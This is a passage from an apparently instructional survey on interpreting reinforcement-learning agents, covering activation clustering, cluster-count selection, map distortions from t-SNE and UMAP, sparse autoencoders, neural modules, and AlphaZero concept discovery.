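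Suppose k = 2 and the starting centres are the two ordinary balls on the right. The other two vectors are nearer to the first centre, so it moves to about (0.2, 0.77). The ball to the right, where the first centre started, is now closer to the second centre and switches clusters. The final clusters are the two right-hand balls, and the left-hand ball with the high ball, with J = 0.275. If the starting centres are instead the ball to the right and the ball to the left, the high ball joins the right-hand balls and J is lower, at 0.253.

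Analysts usually run k-means from many starting points and keep the result with the lowest J. Here they would keep the second grouping, although the first matches the network's preferred actions. The toy network moves left for both the high ball and the ball on the left.

K-means also counts every frame equally, so it can miss rare tactics. For example, 10,000 frames of routine play might form a round cloud with a bell-curve shape and a variance of 0.1 in each direction, with ten frames of an unusual tactic centred 5 units away. Putting the ten frames in the same cluster as the routine play adds about 250 to J, while splitting the routine play in half reduces J by about 640. With k = 2, k-means would therefore divide the routine play into two arbitrary halves and give the unusual tactic no cluster of its own.

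### Distance and scale

A network's largest activations can dominate the clusters even if they don't affect the agent's actions. For example, a network might produce the four activation vectors (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1). The output layer multiplies the first number by 0 and the second by 5, and the agent goes right if the result is positive and left if it is negative, so the action depends only on the sign of the second number.

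With two clusters, k-means can split these vectors in two natural ways. Splitting on the first number puts the centres at (10, 0) and (−10, 0). Every vector is then 1 unit from its centre, so J = 4. Splitting on the second number puts the centres at (0, 1) and (0, −1). Every vector is then 10 units from its centre, so J = 400. The first split has the lowest error, but each of its clusters contains one moment when the agent goes left and one when it goes right. An analyst who predicts a single action for each cluster will be correct half the time, which is no better than chance.

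Multiplying each number by its output weight before clustering changes the vectors to (0, 5), (0, −5), (0, 5) and (0, −5). Splitting on the second number then gives J = 0, while splitting on the first gives J = 100. K-means finds the split on the second number, and its clusters predict every action.

A more common remedy is to put all the units on the same scale. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* in the documentation for UMAP, the mapping software, this makes sense for features that are essentially independent. In the example, dividing each number by its standard deviation turns the four vectors into the corners of a square. Both splits then have J = 4, so which one k-means returns depends on the starting centres. Rescaling stops the first number from dominating, but it doesn't show that the network ignores that number.

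When the agent has several actions, the equivalent of multiplying by the output weights is measuring the distance between two moments' action scores. If W is the matrix of output weights, the distance between activation vectors x and x′ is ‖W(x − x′)‖. This works only for the last hidden layer, because an earlier layer affects the scores through further nonlinear steps.

Reweighting also has a drawback for anyone looking for strategies. In a recurrent network, the first number might store which route the agent is following and affect its actions ten steps later. Multiplying it by zero would erase that information. Clusters based only on the current scores group moments by what the agent is about to do next, which an analyst could mostly learn from a log of its actions. It is sensible to cluster both the original and the reweighted activations and check which groups appear in each.

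### Gaussian mixtures

K-means puts every moment entirely in one cluster, including moments when the agent is changing from one behaviour to another. Remman and Lekkas found a cluster of this kind in Mountain Car, which they classify as a transition because the agent switches the direction in which it accelerates. A Gaussian mixture can instead put a moment partly in one cluster and partly in another. It treats the recording as a sample from k overlapping bell-shaped clouds:

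p(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ N(x; μⱼ, Sⱼ)

Here N is the normal distribution, μⱼ is the centre of cloud j, Sⱼ is its covariance matrix, which describes its width and slant, and wⱼ is the share of moments that come from it. The fitting procedure alternates between two steps, much as k-means does. It first calculates the probability that each moment came from each cloud:

rᵢⱼ = wⱼ N(xᵢ; μⱼ, Sⱼ) / Σₗ wₗ N(xᵢ; μₗ, Sₗ)

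It then recalculates every cloud's centre, covariance and share, weighting each moment by rᵢⱼ, and repeats both steps until the fit stops improving. Suppose two equally common clouds lie on a line, with centres at 0 and 4 and a variance of 1 each. A moment at 1.9 has a 60% probability of coming from the first and a 40% probability of coming from the second. K-means would assign it to the first. The 60% refers to the fitted clouds and doesn't mean that the agent is 60% committed to some strategy.

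Because the clouds can stretch and slant, a mixture can fit long, thin groups that k-means would split. If the covariance matrices are unrestricted, rescaling the units doesn't change which clouds fit best, so units with large activations don't automatically count for more. The best-fitting clouds may still be unrelated to the agent's actions.

This flexibility requires a lot of data. With 512 activations, each covariance matrix contains 131,328 distinct numbers, more than the 120,000 frames in the whole Atari recording. Reducing the data to 50 principal components lowers this to a more practical 1,275 per cloud. Analysts can also use only clouds that don't slant, but this gives up some of the advantage over k-means.

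### Vector quantisation

Vector quantisation is a compression method. It keeps a codebook of k vectors and replaces each activation vector with the number of the nearest entry, so a codebook with eight entries reduces each moment to a number from 0 to 7. The codebook can learn while the recording is still coming in. For each new vector x, the algorithm finds the nearest entry e and moves it a small fraction η of the way towards x:

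e ← e + η(x − e)

This is k-means done one vector at a time. It suits an agent that is still training, because the entries can follow the activations as the weights change. But some entries may never be the nearest to any activation. Those entries never move and go unused, so the number of clusters the analyst asked for is only an upper limit.

When the codebook is part of the network, training can move the activations as well as the entries. A common loss function for this has two terms:

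‖sg(x) − e‖² + β‖x − sg(e)‖²

The symbol sg stands for "stop gradient", which means that the quantity in brackets is treated as a constant when the weights are adjusted. The first term therefore moves the codebook entry towards the activation vector. The second term changes the network to bring its activation vectors closer to the entries, and β sets the strength of this effect. A network trained with the second term will have tighter clusters partly because that term penalizes distance from the entries.

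### How many clusters?

Analysts can't choose the number of clusters by minimizing the squared error J, because adding clusters lets every vector be closer to a centre. For the four vectors in the scaling example, the lowest possible J falls from 404 with one cluster to 4 with two, 2 with three and 0 with four. Analysts sometimes plot these values and look for the number of clusters at which the curve flattens, which here is clearly two. In recordings of real agents, the curve often flattens gradually, so people disagree about which number to choose.

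The silhouette score compares how close a moment is to its own cluster with how close it is to the nearest other cluster. For moment i, let a be its average distance to the other members of its cluster, and let b be its average distance to the members of whichever other cluster is nearest. The score is:

s(i) = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The silhouette score of a moment runs from −1 to 1. A score near 1 means the moment sits well inside its cluster, a score near 0 means it is on a boundary, and a negative score means it is closer to a different cluster. A moment alone in its cluster gets 0 by convention. The analyst calculates the average score for several numbers of clusters, k, and usually picks the k with the highest average.

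| Number of clusters | Lowest squared error J | Average silhouette |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 404 | undefined |
| 2 | 4 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

Two clusters have by far the highest average silhouette in this table, but they split on the first number, which doesn't help predict the action. The split that predicts every action has an average silhouette of −0.45. A high silhouette means that the clusters are compact and separate under the chosen distance. If that distance gives weight to activations the network ignores, those activations will also affect the silhouette.

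A different kind of check is to rerun the algorithm from new starting points, or on a different half of the episodes, and measure how much the clusterings agree. One measure is the Rand index, the share of pairs of moments that both clusterings put together or both keep apart. The two k-means results for the toy paddle network agree on three of the six pairs, which gives a Rand index of 0.5. The adjusted Rand index, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0, meaning they agree no more than expected by chance.

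*A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* clustered heatmaps showing where in a maze each unit in an agent's recurrent layer was most active. It pooled the heatmaps from all its agents and checkpoints and used k = 12. Repeated clustering runs varied slightly but kept finding similar patterns, such as sensitivity to a corridor or to the corner with the goal. The clusters also came in pairs, with one roughly the negative of the other, because a unit can signal "in the corridor" by being unusually active or unusually inactive there. The twelve clusters therefore represented only about six spatial patterns, even though they appeared reliably across runs.

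With Gaussian mixtures, the analyst can choose k more formally by fitting a mixture for each candidate k and picking the one with the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC). The BIC is p ln n − 2 ln L, where p is the number of adjustable parameters, n is the number of observations and L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted mixture. An extra component lowers the BIC only if it improves the fit enough to offset the penalty for its parameters. The BIC assumes independent observations, but consecutive frames are strongly dependent.

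Suppose an extra cluster needs 10 more parameters and raises the log-likelihood by 15 on 600 independent frames. The BIC doubles this gain to 30, which is less than the penalty of 64, so it favors the model without the extra cluster. If the recording instead contains ten near-copies of each frame, the doubled gain is about 300 and the penalty is only 87, so the BIC favors adding the cluster. An analyst who ignores the dependence between frames will therefore tend to find too many clusters.

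Some mixture models let the data influence the number of clusters during fitting. *The Model Knows Another Way* (2026), a study of language models trained by reinforcement learning, applies one such model, a Dirichlet process mixture, to the language models' hidden states. The researchers then merge the components into what they call semantic strategies. Fitting determines the number of fine-grained components, but the number of strategies also depends on the merging, so the decision about how many to use moves to that later step.

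The number of clusters, k, is more realistically treated as a level of detail than as a fact about the agent. A cluster that appears at k = 6, 8 and 12, and in different halves of the episodes, is worth examining. One that appears only at k = 8 needs other supporting evidence.

### Clustering the map or the original activations

Many researchers first reduce the activations to a two-dimensional map with t-SNE or UMAP, then cluster the points on the map. This is convenient because the clusters match the groups a reader can see. But t-SNE and UMAP change the distances that the clustering algorithm uses, so some of the groups may not exist in the original data.

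*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that the strength of clusters in the original data can't always be inferred from a t-SNE map. In one example, the map shows two obvious clusters although the original points are all nearly the same distance apart. In another, the data consist of two clear clusters and one deliberately placed point, but the map shows a shapeless blob. The paper also cites earlier proofs that t-SNE preserves round, well-separated clusters. A clearly separated group on the map could therefore be a real cluster or an artifact, and a silhouette score calculated on the map would be high in both cases.

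*Cluster and then Embed* (2025) points out that real clusters can also overlap in a two-dimensional map because it has too little room to keep them apart. Clustering before drawing the map avoids losing those clusters before the algorithm can find them.

UMAP has similar problems. Its output can be clustered with care, according to the FAQ, but k-means is a poor choice because the groups are not necessarily round. The FAQ recommends methods such as HDBSCAN, which look for dense regions of any shape. UMAP can also split a single group into finer clusters than the data contain, according to the guide to clustering with UMAP. UMAP's developers still consider it useful preparation for density-based clustering because it pulls connected groups of points together.

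Using UMAP before clustering can change the results substantially, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Channelwise Feature Aggregation in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (2025) found for a network that processes radio signals. Clustering the network's activations after UMAP produced 1,176 clusters with no clear physical meaning, while clustering them without UMAP produced 139, some of which corresponded to very strong or very weak signals. The clusters found without UMAP were easier to interpret but included fewer samples, about 19,000 compared with 24,000. The researchers only suspect that tearing caused the difference, and the result comes from one layer of one network.

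One simple way to check a map's clusters against the original data is to run k-means on that data and colour the map by the result. *DRtool* (2025) presents software that lets an analyst do this with a UMAP map. On 1,500 images of handwritten digits, the map and k-means disagreed in three major places. Two k-means clusters formed a single island on the map, one was split into two pieces, and another had merged with its neighbours. These disagreements show where the clustering depends on the method, but not which method was wrong.

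The other check, used in *ClusterGraph* (2024), takes k-means clusters from a UMAP map and calculates the distances between them in the original ten-dimensional data. One cluster that sat far from the rest on the map was not an outlier in those data, while one near the middle was much further from the others than it appeared.

A silhouette calculated on the original activations avoids the map's distortions, but it can't help choose the map's settings. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) explains that changing t-SNE's perplexity or UMAP's number of neighbours doesn't change the original distances, so the silhouette is the same for every setting.

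### Finding segments of a route

The navigation study ran k-means on a UMAP map, which UMAP's developers advise against, but followed it with better tests. Its simulated agents walk through a maze to a target at the end of a corridor. In some episodes, a pink wall blocks a shortcut into the corridor, so the agent has to take a longer route.

The researchers recorded the activations of the 64 units in the recurrent layer over 100 episodes, half with the shortcut open. They reduced each vector to two dimensions with UMAP, ran k-means with k = 4, and plotted the agent's locations for each cluster. In well-trained agents, the clusters often corresponded to segments of the route. The clearest division was between moments in the corridor and moments below it, but the long route and the shortcut also often fell into separate clusters.

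The algorithm had no access to the agent's position, but the agent's observations include its distance to the surrounding walls. A network usually responds similarly to similar observations, so it isn't surprising that the algorithm separated the corridor from the rest of the maze. The separation between the two routes is more interesting, because the agent passes through many of the same places on both routes on its way to the corridor.

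To test this without the map, the researchers grouped the moments by the route the agent took in that episode. They measured how far apart the two groups were in all 64 dimensions using the Wasserstein distance, which pairs up vectors from the two groups so that the total distance is as small as possible. For moments before the corridor, the distance between the groups grew during training, and agents with a larger distance used the shortcut more often. This result doesn't depend on UMAP or on the choice of four clusters, so it is much stronger evidence than the original picture.

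The difference between the two groups could simply reflect what the agents saw. A good agent takes the shortcut when it is open and the long route when it is closed, so as agents improve, the groups increasingly differ in whether the pink wall is present. The researchers repeated the measurement using only episodes with the shortcut open, and the relationship with performance remained. They also recorded the actions of one agent, which used the shortcut about 60% of the time, and forced every agent to repeat them so that all the agents saw the same things. The two groups still moved apart over the course of training.

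The last experiment supports a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that the agents encode the route they intend to take. Because another agent chooses the actions, the separation need not reflect the intentions of the network under study. It may instead come from a memory of the route so far, which a recurrent layer can build up from what the agent sees along the way. Such a memory would hold more than the agent's current position, but it would not be a plan.

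### Semantic clustering in Procgen

The navigation study trained agents in the ordinary way and then clustered their activations. Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2025) instead made clustering part of the agent in *Enhancing Interpretability in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Semantic Clustering*, the published version of their work on Procgen. They use "semantic clustering" to mean that a network groups inputs by meaning rather than by visual similarity.

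They chose Procgen because its levels vary. In Ninja, a platform game, the ledges are in different places in each level, so two high jumps can have quite different scenery. If the network puts them in the same cluster, it can't be because the whole screen looks the same, as it might in Atari. Some similarities remain, since the character and the mushroom at the end of a level are recognisable wherever they appear. Zhang and colleagues' code covers four games (CoinRun, FruitBot, Jumper and Ninja) and trains each agent for 25 million steps on easy levels.

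At each step, their agent does the following:

1. A feature extractor turns the screen into an activation vector.
2. A second network reduces the vector to two numbers, which are a position on a map.
3. A vector quantiser finds the codebook entry nearest to that position and outputs its code.
4. The agent combines the code with the original activation vector, and calculates its action probabilities from both.

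Training adjusts all of these parts together. The PPO loss rewards good play, and other losses shape the map and the codebook. The codes are meaningless early in training and could disrupt learning, so a control factor keeps their influence small at first and increases it later.

Zhang and colleagues report that their agents scored about as well as ordinary PPO agents. Varying the number of codes did not lower the scores either, so the scores offer little help in deciding how many codes to use. When the researchers pointed at individual positions on the Ninja map to see the matching screens, they found smaller groups inside the eight clusters.

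Using a new random seed or only half the states had rearranged the t-SNE map, but their map also stayed stable in both tests. This stability comes partly from the design. t-SNE positions points relative to each other, so removing half of them can move the rest. After training, the new agent's map is a fixed function of the activation vector, so a state's position doesn't depend on which other states are in the sample. A more demanding test would be to retrain the agent from scratch and see whether the same clusters return. The checkpoints the researchers released for Ninja, FruitBot and Jumper all come from the same training seed.

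For Ninja with eight codes, they describe the clusters as follows:

| Code | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Walks across the first platform, then makes a high jump to a higher ledge |
| 1 | Makes small jumps in the middle of the scene |
| 2 | Walks from the far left to where code 0 begins, or crosses the first platform and prepares to jump when there is no higher ledge |
| 3 | Walks along a ledge and prepares to jump to a higher one |
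| 4 | Has made a high jump and can no longer see the ledge below |
| 5 | Walks along a ledge and prepares to jump to one at the same height or lower |
| 6 | Makes a high jump with the ledge below still in sight |
| 7 | Moves to the right edge of the scene and touches the mushroom |

Codes 3 and 5 are the best candidates for clusters based on meaning. In both, the agent is walking along a ledge, but the jump that follows is different. Codes 4 and 6 are less convincing, because both are high jumps and they differ in whether a ledge is visible on the screen. Code 2 covers two different behaviours. Using varied levels therefore weakens, but does not remove, the objection that clusters only reflect what is on the screen.

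Zhang and colleagues also had people rate, on a five-point scale, whether the clips in a cluster showed the same skill, whether the clips matched the written description, and whether the clusters helped them understand the agent's decisions. The averages ranged from about 4.1 to 4.5, which is decent evidence that people find the clusters coherent. The ratings are weaker evidence that the clusters improve understanding, since people can feel that they understand an agent without being able to predict it. Asking them to sort unlabelled clips or say what the agent would do next would test their understanding directly.

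### What built-in clusters imply for ordinary agents

The Procgen agent's policy is designed to take the cluster code as an input, so a researcher could change the code from 3 to 5 during play and see whether the agent prepares for a different jump. An ordinary agent has no such code, and an analyst who clusters its activations afterwards adds labels that the network doesn't use.

The extra losses also partly produce the Procgen clusters, because they reward the network for forming a map with tight groups. Finding tight groups afterwards is therefore weak evidence that an ordinary PPO agent would have formed them. Similar scores don't show that it would, because two networks can play equally well while computing their actions differently.

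Zhang and colleagues make the broader claim that semantic clustering is an inherent capacity of neural networks. Running the same analysis on an untrained network, as with the Atari maps, would show how much of the grouping comes from training. Researchers could also put a stop gradient between the agent and the clustering module, so that the module reads the activations without reshaping them and the agent stays closer to an ordinary one.

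Even with the gradient stopped, the module would still learn to arrange those activations into neat groups on its own map. A researcher could test whether the groups exist in an ordinary agent by training one with plain PPO, running k-means on its original activation vectors, and using the adjusted Rand index to compare the clusters with the Procgen agent's codes for the same screens. High agreement would suggest that ordinary training produces similar groups. Even if agreement were low, the codes could still describe the agent that was built to use them well.

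## Describing each moment by several features at once

A clustering algorithm gives each moment one label. But in Seaquest, the submarine can be low on oxygen, close to an enemy and carrying a diver all at once, and each of these can affect the best move. Three yes-or-no properties that vary independently produce eight combinations, and n properties produce 2ⁿ. Giving each combination its own cluster would take 1,024 clusters for ten properties, which leaves about 117 frames per cluster in a recording as large as the Atari one. Twenty properties would require almost nine clusters for every frame.

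An analyst who asks for only eight clusters will lose most of the ten properties. Moments with an enemy nearby, for instance, might be spread across all eight clusters, and no cluster's name would mention the enemy. Even with 1,024 clusters, one for each combination of properties, the labels wouldn't show that two clusters both have low oxygen. Listing the properties that hold at each moment takes only ten labels and shows what the moments have in common.

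This argument depends on the properties varying independently, and in many games they don't. In Breakout, the ball rarely gets above the wall before there is a tunnel through it, so some combinations of properties almost never occur and a few clusters may cover the rest.

### Sparse autoencoders

A network can represent a property without dedicating a unit to it. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains that a robot policy represents far more quantities than a layer has units. As a result, each unit mixes parts of many quantities, and one quantity, such as the gripper's action, spreads over several units. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in activation space that each represent one property.

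A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that learns such directions from recorded activations. It rewrites each activation vector h as a sum of a few features from a long list:

- The encoder calculates how strongly each feature is on: z = max(0, W₁h + b₁). The vector z has one number per feature, usually many more than h has units.
- The decoder rebuilds the activation vector from those strengths: ĥ = W₂z + b₂. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature.
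- The loss is ‖h − ĥ‖² + β Σⱼ zⱼ. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises having features on, so most of the numbers in z become zero.

Training usually keeps every feature direction at length 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by halving all the strengths and doubling all the directions. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest strengths. K-means is the extreme case in which exactly one feature is on, always at strength 1, and its direction is the cluster's centre.

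The penalty can produce features that people wouldn't choose. Suppose low oxygen has the direction (1, 0), a nearby enemy has the direction (0, 1), and the activation vector is (3, 4). The autoencoder can rebuild the vector using these two features at strengths 3 and 4, with a penalty of 7β. But if it also has a feature for "low oxygen and a nearby enemy" with the direction (0.6, 0.8), it can rebuild the vector using that feature alone at strength 5, with a penalty of 5β. An autoencoder with spare features may therefore use them for common combinations, which brings back part of the problem with clusters.

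### Matching features to game concepts

The features come without names. If the analyst has logged game variables, they can compare each feature with each concept by precision and recall. Precision is how often the concept holds when the feature is on, and recall is how often the feature is on when the concept holds. If a feature is on in 100 frames, 90 of them with low oxygen, and the recording has 300 low-oxygen frames, the precision is 90% and the recall is 30%. The feature might stand for something narrower, such as low oxygen with a diver on board. The 90% precision would also be weak evidence of a link to low oxygen if 85% of all frames had low oxygen.

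*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* applies these measures to the puzzle agent that has to work out a hidden rule from its own history. GOHR stands for the Game of Hidden Rules. The agent picks an object from a board of nine and puts it in one of four buckets, and the game accepts or rejects the move. Each episode uses one of two rules:

| Shape | Bucket under rule 1 | Bucket under rule 2 |
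|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 1 |
| Star | 1 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

No shape goes into the same bucket under both rules, so one move that follows either rule shows which rule applies. The agent often starts by following rule 2 and switches after a rejection.

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the agent's saved activations and tested it on 10,000 held-out samples. Their eight concepts covered which shape the agent selected and which bucket it chose. For each concept, they grouped all features with a precision of at least 80%, then measured how often at least one feature in the group was active when the concept held.

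| Concepts | Recall of the group | Precision of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Four shapes | 78.5% | 72.2% |
| Four buckets | 100% | 51.3% |

Recall for buckets is perfect, but precision is only 51.3%. Each feature in the group has a precision of at least 80%, but the group's precision can be much lower because the features are correct in the same moments and incorrect in different ones. For example, four features might each be on in the same eight correct moments and in two incorrect moments of their own. Together they would be on in 16 moments, only eight of them correct.

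It also isn't surprising that the activations contain the chosen bucket, since the network is about to output it. The researchers further encouraged the autoencoder to keep this information by adding a third term to its loss that rewards predicting the agent's action scores from the features. A fairer test of the method would drop that term.

The features combine as the argument from combinations requires. In one episode under rule 1, the agent tried a triangle in bucket 2, and features for "triangle" and "bucket 2" were both on. After that move was rejected, the agent put a triangle in bucket 3. The "triangle" features stayed on, and "bucket 3" features replaced the "bucket 2" features. In this way, eight groups of features can describe all 16 pairings of shape and bucket.

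Two individual features come closer to a strategy. One is on at the start of episodes when the agent puts circles in bucket 1, which succeeds about half the time. The other is on when the agent puts squares in bucket 2, which consistently succeeds. An observer who knows the rules can recognise the first as a test of rule 2 and the second as play under rule 1. But "a circle goes in bucket 1 early in the episode" describes the first feature equally well. The study also did not change either feature to see whether the agent would stop testing or switching.

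### Training a network to form modules

A sparse autoencoder analyses an agent without changing it. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, instead trained agents whose networks separate into modules, groups of units with strong connections to each other and weak connections to the rest. Several modules can be active at once, so this method can also give a moment more than one label. The agents moved through small two- or three-dimensional grids towards a goal or the correct key, using policy networks with two hidden layers of 32 units.

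The pipeline works as follows:

1. Give every unit a position on a plane and penalise long connections during training. A weight w over a distance d costs λ log((d − 0.95)|w| + 1). Layers are 1 apart, so a weight of 1 costs about 0.05λ if it goes straight to the next layer and almost 0.38λ if it crosses the full width of the network.
2. Regularly swap the positions of units within a layer, so that important connections can become short ones.
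3. Remove weights smaller than 1% of the largest in their layer, then continue training without the penalty.
4. Use a community-detection algorithm to find groups of strongly connected units. Merge adjacent groups as long as this makes them more isolated or more similar to groups of units whose activations rise and fall together.
5. Replace all of a module's weights with −50, which effectively disables it, and count how the agent's actions change over 10,000 episodes.

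Each module controlled movement along one axis. In one network for the key task, disabling a module cut up and down moves from 51% of all actions to 2%. In a three-dimensional network, disabling a module cut forward and backward moves from 36% to 6%. This is good evidence of what the modules do, but movement along one axis is only a component of a strategy such as "go to the correct key", which needs both axes. None of the modules corresponds to a whole strategy of this kind.

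When modules first emerged, the agents' success also fell, by 11.4% and 12.5% in the two tasks with moving obstacles but by only 0.8% in the key task. As with the Procgen agent's built-in clusters, finding modules in these agents doesn't mean that an ordinary agent has them.

Soligo and colleagues also trained an agent to play Pong, where two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The agent's paddle moves along only one axis, and the network formed a single module. But the penalty removed so many connections that the rest were easy to inspect. Some networks achieved a perfect score with 37 parameters, compared with 435 without the penalty.

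The small Pong network still had strong connections from the opponent's position. The opponent always tries to keep its paddle level with the ball, so an agent can follow that paddle instead of the ball, but it would then play badly against an opponent that moved differently. Soligo and colleagues removed the opponent's position from the input and retrained the agent, which could still reach a perfect score. They credit Delfosse and colleagues with finding this flaw in 2024, so they knew what to look for. The Pong result is stronger support for making networks sparse than for dividing them into modules.

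### Concept vectors in AlphaZero

These methods work best when the analyst already has words for what the agent does. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, may rely on ideas that chess players have no words for. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that many human chess concepts correspond to patterns in AlphaZero's network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people don't have.

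AlphaZero chooses moves by combining its network with a search that explores possible continuations. For a given position, Schut and colleagues took the line of play the search preferred and a line it rated worse, and recorded one layer's activations at every step of both. They then looked for a vector v that satisfies:

v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every step t

Here zₜ⁺ is the activation vector at step t of the good line, and zₜ⁻ is the one at the same step of the poor line. Among the vectors v that meet these conditions, they chose the one whose entries have the smallest total absolute value, which leaves most entries at zero. The conditions need some positive margin, because otherwise a vector of zeros would meet them. They also added poor lines that branch off one or more moves later, which gives v more conditions to satisfy. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.

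Because v has to separate two whole lines of play, it is closer to a strategy than to a feature of a single moment. However, one of the layers has 16,384 units, and with so many dimensions, some vector will separate almost any two lines. Most candidates will therefore be useless, so filtering them matters as much as searching for them.

Schut and colleagues started from positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, so that any concept would be one it learned late. They then applied two filters:

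- **Teachability.** They found other positions that fit the concept and used some of them to train an earlier version of AlphaZero, which agreed with the final version's move less than 20% of the time. A useful concept should help this student on positions it hasn't seen, and help more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The requirement for a student that didn't already know the concept removed 97.6% of the concepts.
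- **Novelty.** They tried to rebuild each vector from the main directions of activation in AlphaZero's games, and again from those in grandmasters' games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction. This removed 27.1% of the remainder.

Fewer than 2% of candidates survived both. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved chess puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

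| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the grandmasters' accuracy rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, scored the same on three and did worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough for White to give up the queen a few moves later and come out ahead. A second puzzle for the same concept involves a quiet queen move and an unusual pawn sacrifice. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for longer-term and preventive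 goals, but acknowledge that it isn't clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common.

The grandmasters probably learned something about how AlphaZero plays, but they may not have learned these concepts. Schut and colleagues note that the sample is small and that the first puzzles may have primed the players to look for counterintuitive moves. They included a comparison with random positions for the student network but not for the grandmasters. A second group that studied random AlphaZero positions would show whether the concept vectors helped.

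### Would another run find the same features?

Training a sparse autoencoder twice on the same activations can produce different features, because each run starts from different random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, using language models, the subject of most sparse autoencoder research. They paired up the features from two runs and counted a pair as shared if its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical. Only 30% were shared in an autoencoder with 131,000 features for the model Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for a much smaller model. Some of the unshared features were easy to explain, so a second run may not find the same feature even if it has a clear name.

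Stability also depends heavily on how many features are on at a time. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that about 64% of features were stable with 64 on at a time, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. Instability also occurs outside language models. *PhysSAE* (2026) studied small networks that solve physics equations and found an average similarity of about 0.35 between matched features, which it interpreted as a sign that different runs find different but equally valid decompositions.

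Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the best reply in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of the language model GPT-2, and most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. As a group, the unstable features still covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not entirely arbitrary.

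In three dimensions, for example, one run might describe a space with features along its three axes, while another uses a feature that points equally along all three. The second run's feature has a similarity of only 0.58 to each axis, so it counts as new even though it lies in the same space. An analyst can therefore trust the space more than the name given to any one direction in it.

An analyst should train several autoencoders and name only the features that recur. Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders with a penalty like the one in the GOHR study were more stable than those that keep a fixed number of features. This is encouraging for the GOHR features, but the GOHR study describes only one autoencoder, so it is unknown which of its features would recur in others.

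Choosing a better autoencoder is difficult because the usual scores are unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested six measures from the standard benchmark for language-model autoencoders. Two failed several checks, and at some settings their scores fell as the autoencoder trained. The most reliable measure used 113 datasets instead of the five in an older version, but even it did not reliably distinguish similar autoencoders. Evaluation is easier in small games, because researchers often know which concepts matter and can check the features against them.

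Features that reconstruct activations almost perfectly can still omit something the agent needs. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* on robot policies that follow written instructions using camera images. In one layer of a policy called OpenVLA, their autoencoder captured 99.9% of the variance, but the robot's success rate fell from 68% to zero when they replaced the layer's activations with the reconstructions. A second policy still succeeded more than 95% of the time after the same replacement. It is therefore worth running the agent on the reconstructed activations before naming the features.

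### When to use features and when to use clusters

Features are more useful than clusters when several facts matter at once and can occur in any combination, or when the reader wants to know why two similar moments led to different actions. In Seaquest, a feature for "diver on board" would directly identify the difference between a submarine that surfaces and one that stays just below. Clusters are easier to read when the agent moves between a few mutually exclusive situations, such as walking along a ledge and jumping in Ninja. One label per moment is also much easier to follow than thousands of mostly unnamed features.

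But a list of features can leave the strategy unstated. "Low oxygen", "diver on board" and "near the surface" could all be on while the agent refuels, but none of them specifies the order of its moves. In terms of Sutton and colleagues' options framework, features can help describe when a strategy may start or stop, but not the sub-policy the agent follows in between.

Jin and colleagues use both methods. They find key moments in the robot arm's movement and cluster them into recurring events, using camera images, the robot's state and progress through the task. Then they rank the features by how their activity changes around each event. A feature might spike as the robot makes contact with an object, or switch on when the gripper closes and stay on. People can recognise the events, and the features indicate what changes inside the network when they occur. The events come from the robot's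 behaviour rather than its activations, so the method doesn't guarantee that they will match the features. It misses anything that leaves the arm's path unchanged, such as an object slipping from the gripper.

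## Dividing an episode into phases

Clusters and features both describe single moments, but a strategy extends over many. Even with every frame labeled, an analyst who wants to know when the agent started and stopped digging a tunnel has to divide the episode into phases, which are stretches of consecutive steps with the same label.

### Why single frames are not enough

When an algorithm labels each frame separately, the labels tend to flicker between strategies. Suppose an agent follows one strategy for 100 steps and the algorithm mislabels each frame with a probability of 5%. On average, it mislabels five frames, and if these are scattered, they split the phase into six pieces.

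Labels that change often can also be accurate and still hide the strategy. In Zahavy and colleagues' Breakout recording, the label switched among three clusters as the ball bounced, although the agent was digging its tunnel the whole time.

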